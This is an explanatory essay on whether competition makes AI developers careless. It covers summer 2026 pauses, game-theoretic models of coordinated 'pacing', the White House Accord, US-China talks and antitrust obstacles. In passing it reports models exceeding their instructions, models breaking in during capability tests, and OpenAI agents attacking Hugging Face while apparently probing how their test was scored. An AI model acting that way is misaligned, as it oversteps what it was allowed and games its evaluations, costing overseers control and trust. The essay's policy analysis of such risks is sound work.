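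The best evidence of restraint is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after finding, before release, that it exceeded its instructions. OpenAI shelved it within days of Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5, when competition gave it a strong reason to hurry. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company without competitors might have shelved it too.

The shorter pauses are weaker evidence because companies lost little by pausing. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, a two-week delay sets a company back roughly half a point, well within the margin of error for most scores. Companies that paused in the same month as a rival lost even less ground. These pauses also followed incidents that had hurt other organizations, so they show that companies respond to visible failures, which takes less care than preventing them.

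If competition limited the pauses, internal records might show that a company resumed training before its new safeguards were ready, or that it shortened a pause after a rival's launch. Companies could help outsiders judge this by publishing a list of the safeguards in place on the day training resumed.

### Were the summer's incidents caused by haste?

Mistakes explain at least part of what happened. Anthropic said that three break-ins by its models occurred during tests it had set up incorrectly. At OpenAI, the models' own behavior also contributed. METR, which examined the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

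Haste could have contributed to both accidents. Staff who are short of time make more mistakes in setting up a test and are more likely to miss strange behavior. But the fact that two companies had similar accidents within a few months doesn't show that both were rushing. Their models had reached similar levels of ability at about the same time, so the companies could have run into the same unfamiliar problem while working at a reasonable pace.

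The break-ins happened during tests of dangerous abilities. These tests are a precaution, and a company that skipped them would have had no such incidents to report. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of carelessness unless we know how many tests each company ran.

The case that companies acted hastily would be much stronger if engineers had warned of a weakness and managers had gone ahead anyway to meet a schedule, especially one they had set with a rival in mind. Outsiders may eventually learn whether this happened, because the Federal Trade Commission can demand internal documents, and an official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that it was investigating the leading AI companies.

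### What pushes companies toward care

Lawsuits can also push AI companies to be more careful. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. Within weeks of the lawsuit, it announced parental controls for ChatGPT, so legal and public pressure probably had some effect even before a verdict.

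Concern for reputation can make companies more careful or less careful. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Investors seem to have punished Google for rushing, though some may have sold because it appeared to be falling behind Microsoft.

The threat of a lawsuit does less to make companies careful about the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% yearly risk of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. It would refuse to pay $3 billion a year for a precaution that removed the risk, even though society would gain from the precaution.

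In principle, insurance could correct this. An insurer that had to pay for the whole accident would charge at least $10 billion a year, and it could offer a large discount to a company that took the precaution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers could make AI developers more careful by inspecting them, pricing their risks and refusing to cover bad practices. Trout thinks this would help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since customers already pressure companies to make their products work. But insurance can also make a company careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents.

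The company in the example wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily, because it would pay $10 billion to avoid losing $1 billion. Trout therefore wants governments to require cover for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialized insurer that the developers own together. He works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, so he has an interest in the idea. However, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies.

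### What experts expect

Many experts think competition will do serious harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's anonymous reasoning between rounds. They rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5. Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems scored 3.49, tying for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

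On average, the experts who rated competition gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no extra measures against AI risks. With "pragmatic" measures, the figure fell to 7%. This was a larger proportional drop than for the other two risks at the top of the list, so the experts may consider competition easier to manage. But Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

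These numbers are opinions about the future, so they don't show that companies have already become less careful. They also depend on a broad definition of catastrophe, which includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Alphabet's shareholders lost more than four times that much, on paper, on one day in October 2026. Forecasting tournaments that counted only disasters killing hundreds of millions of people produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

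The experts answered somewhat differently when Saeri and colleagues asked all of them to pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and competition wasn't among the top five.

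## Could rivals slow down together?

In theory, competing AI companies can slow down together without a government forcing them to, if the danger is high enough and they can see what their rivals are doing. They have not yet done so. By early December 2026, six American companies had agreed to audit their safety controls, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but neither agreement limited how fast anyone develops AI.

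People in the industry call it "pacing" when a company deliberately slows its development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up.

### When would companies choose to slow down?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would choose to develop AI more slowly than they could. In their model, each firm can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum and can change its speed at any time in response to its rival. Safety research advances at a steady speed below that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

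A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 15%. If both race, each firm's profits grow by about 5% a year. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed and both firms slow down to match it, their profits grow by only 2.5% a year, but they face no danger. Racing therefore adds 2.5 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth. If the yearly chance of disaster is below 2.5%, both firms would rather race, and no promise to slow down would last.

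The calculation changes for a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens. If it slows to half speed, it gives up half of the 20% a year that its own progress brings, or 10%. If it is ahead, slowing down removes the danger for a while, because the danger depends on the most capable AI. But the firm gains only if the chance of disaster is above 10% a year.

| Yearly chance of disaster when AI is ahead of safety research | Safety research at half the maximum speed | Safety research at three quarters of the maximum speed |
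|---|---|---|
| Firms can't sustain pacing | below 2.5% | below 1.25% |
| Firms may race or pace | 2.5% to 10% | 1.25% to 5% |
| Firms won't keep racing | above 10% | above 5% |

In the middle range, the firms are in a stag hunt, so each will slow down only if it expects the other to. They can hold each other to a slower pace if each is ready to race as soon as the other speeds up.

Faster safety research helps because firms give up less speed to stay safe. It also makes racing somewhat less dangerous, which could encourage firms to race, but Fudenberg and Koh show that this effect never outweighs the first in their model. Even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race if each firm expects the other to race.

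Slowing down together is hardest for the leader. In the arrangement Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader slows down and waits for its rival to catch up, and then the two advance together. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader may not be willing to wait that long.

Tan is much more pessimistic, concluding that a bigger catastrophe doesn't discourage racing at all, because each side expects the other to deploy AGI anyway. The two models differ mainly in whether one side's restraint can lead the other to show restraint too. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence against this prediction.

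### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

If rivals learn about a new model only when it is released, a company can agree to slow down, secretly keep developing at full speed, and build a lead before anyone responds.

Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before each firm's progress becomes visible. In the example above, with safety research at half speed, firms that discount future profits by 10% a year and face a 3% yearly chance of disaster can sustain pacing only if the delay is under about 11 months. With a 5% chance of disaster, the delay can be almost five years, because racing in secret is much riskier for the firm that does it. If the chance of disaster is above 10%, firms can sustain pacing with any delay. These limits depend on the invented numbers, but secrecy makes pacing hardest to sustain when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

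Outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the delay by reporting on its unreleased models, but only if rivals learn what they find.

### What a common rule could achieve

Gan estimates how much more a rule binding every developer would achieve than restraint by one. The model covers the period from the first AI that can do machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers decides what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The common rule requires all three to spend the same share on making AI more capable, chosen to maximize their combined payoff.

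In the model, developers that race spend half their compute on research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 5.8%. The extra time helps because safety knowledge builds up, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds.

The common rule limits developers to spending 0.06% of their compute on research, yet it makes the period only about four times as long. The effect is this small because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research has strongly diminishing returns to compute.

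Developers race for two reasons in this model. First, a head start makes a developer more likely to become the market leader, but only at its rivals' expense, so the three gain nothing as a group. Second, a catastrophe at any developer would ruin all three, but each considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. Gan removes each reason in turn to see how much difference it makes.

| Situation | Compute spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
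|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize but take full account of the risk to rivals | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Being first brings no prize, but they ignore the risk to rivals | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(The 37 months is calculated from Gan's formula.) Either change alone removes more than half of the risk, because the two reasons strengthen each other. The share of the risk due to the prize therefore depends on which change comes first. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first but only 39% if it is done second, an average of 65%.

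A developer that slows down alone achieves much less. If only one of the three follows the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. The other two still compete with each other, and a catastrophe at either would ruin the careful developer too. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word.

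None of these figures are measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers use half their compute for research, then sets the pull of the prize at whatever strength produces that result. The model therefore shows how strong the pull would have to be if real companies were racing for a prize, but it can't show that they are.

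If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, a drop of about 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so the risk to rivals matters more. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is below about 12%, no prize, however strong, can explain why developers would spend half their compute on research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe, though the researchers weren't asked to assume such rapid progress.

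In the model, if every developer published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real developers publish late and keep some work private, and whatever they publish also helps foreign rivals.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

The recent push for pacing began in July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signers urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown.

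Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in a September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, his two main reasons were that AI was beginning to speed up the development of better AI, and that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown that existing safeguards weren't good enough. As a first step, he proposed that independent evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. He also asked the government to waive competition law so that rival developers could discuss joint limits on their pace.

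Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg was less keen, arguing that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. But customers' caution does little to prevent disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

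Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that companies can most easily adopt alone. METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests what they could achieve. Rivals learned from it roughly how much faster Anthropic was improving its AI, but they had to take much of the assessment on trust because of redactions.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI of all kinds.) Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's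 AI Strategy*, 2026), and it doesn't limit how fast the companies can develop AI.

The companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire the auditors and form the internal teams by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees will aim to review compliance by that date too. So at the time of the meeting, nobody could judge how well the audits would work.

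Even good audits might not slow the race. If they led every developer in Gan's model to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, developers would feel safer and put all their remaining compute into research. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% for the same safety effort under a common rule. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so rivals may not learn enough from them to trust each other.

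### What the United States and China have agreed

In May 2026, American and Chinese officials held their first talks about AI since 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. The White House said the two sides would hold the dialogue by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

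On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that both governments promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.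 The next summit was due in Miami in December.

An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Sharing test methods could also help the two countries agree on what counts as dangerous, which they would have to do before setting any limit. But neither government would learn how fast the other is developing AI, so these measures would do little to ease the security dilemma.

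The two leaders also disagree in public. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said at the same meeting that AI needed care, but that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of it. Each position suits the country's place in the race, since the leading country loses more from a joint slowdown.

### Would a slowdown be legal?

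The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between rivals to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as such a restriction, because the companies would be agreeing to delay better products. A law on joint research offers only partial protection.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its stated purpose. He thinks the companies would have been legally safer talking about joint safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

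Officials see little need for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that hearing companies ask for regulation and an exemption together set off "all of my alarm bells", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

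The officials and the developers are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. American authorities said in 2014 that companies may generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and sharing safety research looks similar. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said it needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. But according to Mondaq, the 2014 policy doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In Gan's model, that kind of agreement removes most of the risk.

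Legal uncertainty could discourage companies from slowing down together even if they would eventually win in court. In September, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether cooperation on safety needs special protection.

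There is also a good reason to keep competition law in place. Clubic notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that set safety standards together could be tempted to agree not to exceed them. Congress could avoid much of the legal problem by passing its own limit on how fast companies develop AI, because they would then be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement.

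### Could anyone catch a cheat?

Inspectors could check compliance with some Cold War arms treaties by counting missiles and launchers. Counting chips wouldn't be enough to enforce a limit on AI research, because the same chips can serve customers and run experiments on the same day.

A little cheating could make a big difference. Suppose three developers follow Gan's common rule, and one secretly moves 3% of its compute from serving customers to research. By Gan's formulas, it would finish in about 37 months while its rivals took 69, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from a third to about 85%. It would still have the same number of chips and much the same electricity bill.

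An evaluator with an employee's access might notice secret experiments, since the company would have to keep them out of its own records or run them in a data center the evaluator didn't know about. The problem is harder between countries, because China and the United States would each have to let foreigners see how their best data centers are used, including any that do military work. The September and November announcements include nothing close to that level of access.

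A looser rule would be easier to check. If developers could still spend 10% of their compute on research, secretly adding 3% would gain them only a couple of months. But by Gan's estimate, a 10% limit would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 52%.

### Could companies afford to slow down?

AI companies have already promised to pay for years of computing, and slowing down wouldn't cancel those contracts.

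While pacing, a developer could use these chips to serve more customers instead of leaving them idle. Under Gan's common rule, customers would get about 95% of the compute. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took about 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, so it would have to sell roughly three and a half times as much of its capacity. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, but they might not want that much more, especially if its models had almost stopped improving. Gan's model leaves customer revenue out of developers' payoffs, so it can't show whether developers could pay their bills during a slowdown that long.

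A shorter slowdown is easier to imagine. If every leading developer delayed its next model by a few months, none would lose customers to the others. Developers with large debts and little cash would still come under financial strain first and have the most reason to leave the agreement.

### What about newcomers?

A pact among today's leaders works only if nobody outside it catches up. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% in a race between two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four. The Accord's six signatories don't include Amazon, Microsoft, or any Chinese developer.

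Epoch AI found that open models lag the frontier by about four months, so a year's pause by the leaders would give open-model developers plenty of time to catch up. They might then slow down too, since some of them learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. Going beyond the frontier also takes more compute than most companies can get quickly. A government could therefore extend the pause to newcomers by controlling large-scale computing, for example by requiring a license for very large training runs.

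The US government hasn't shown any wish to slow down with its rivals. The task force that Trump set up in October is supposed to keep America in the lead and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That report is due around the start of February 2027.

### The case against pacing

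A slowdown delays AI's benefits along with its dangers. Gan discounts the future by 3% a year, and at that rate, finishing in 69 months instead of 18 reduces the value of finishing by about 12%. That loss is small compared with the benefit of avoiding most of a 75% chance of catastrophe. But if racing carried only a 5% risk, even removing all of it wouldn't justify such a long wait. Someone with a fatal illness could lose far more than 12% from a four-year delay in medical research. However, the developers' payoffs in the model also leave out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. People who disagree about pacing often disagree mainly about how likely that catastrophe is.

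Other critics think the leading companies want protection from competition. Ferguson said they were asking for barriers that would shield them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". According to Clubic, David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but accept that companies should hold safety talks under the right structure.

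These critics have their own interests, since Cohere competes with the companies it criticizes. But their suspicion is reasonable, because a limit that froze every developer's position would help whoever was in front. The leaders would be more credible if they accepted a rule that restricted only the largest developers, or one that let smaller rivals catch up, as the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

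The most influential objection in Washington is that China would overtake the United States. Chinese developers lag American ones by an average of seven months, so they would take the lead if they kept up their pace while the Americans paused for longer than that. They might not keep it up, because they have fewer advanced chips and some of them appear to rely on copying American models. A slowdown that included China would remove the problem, but American officials would need proof that Chinese developers were complying. Chinese officials would have to believe that the United States wasn't using safety as a pretext to preserve its lead, but Washington had tightened its chip controls only three days before the Shenzhen meeting.
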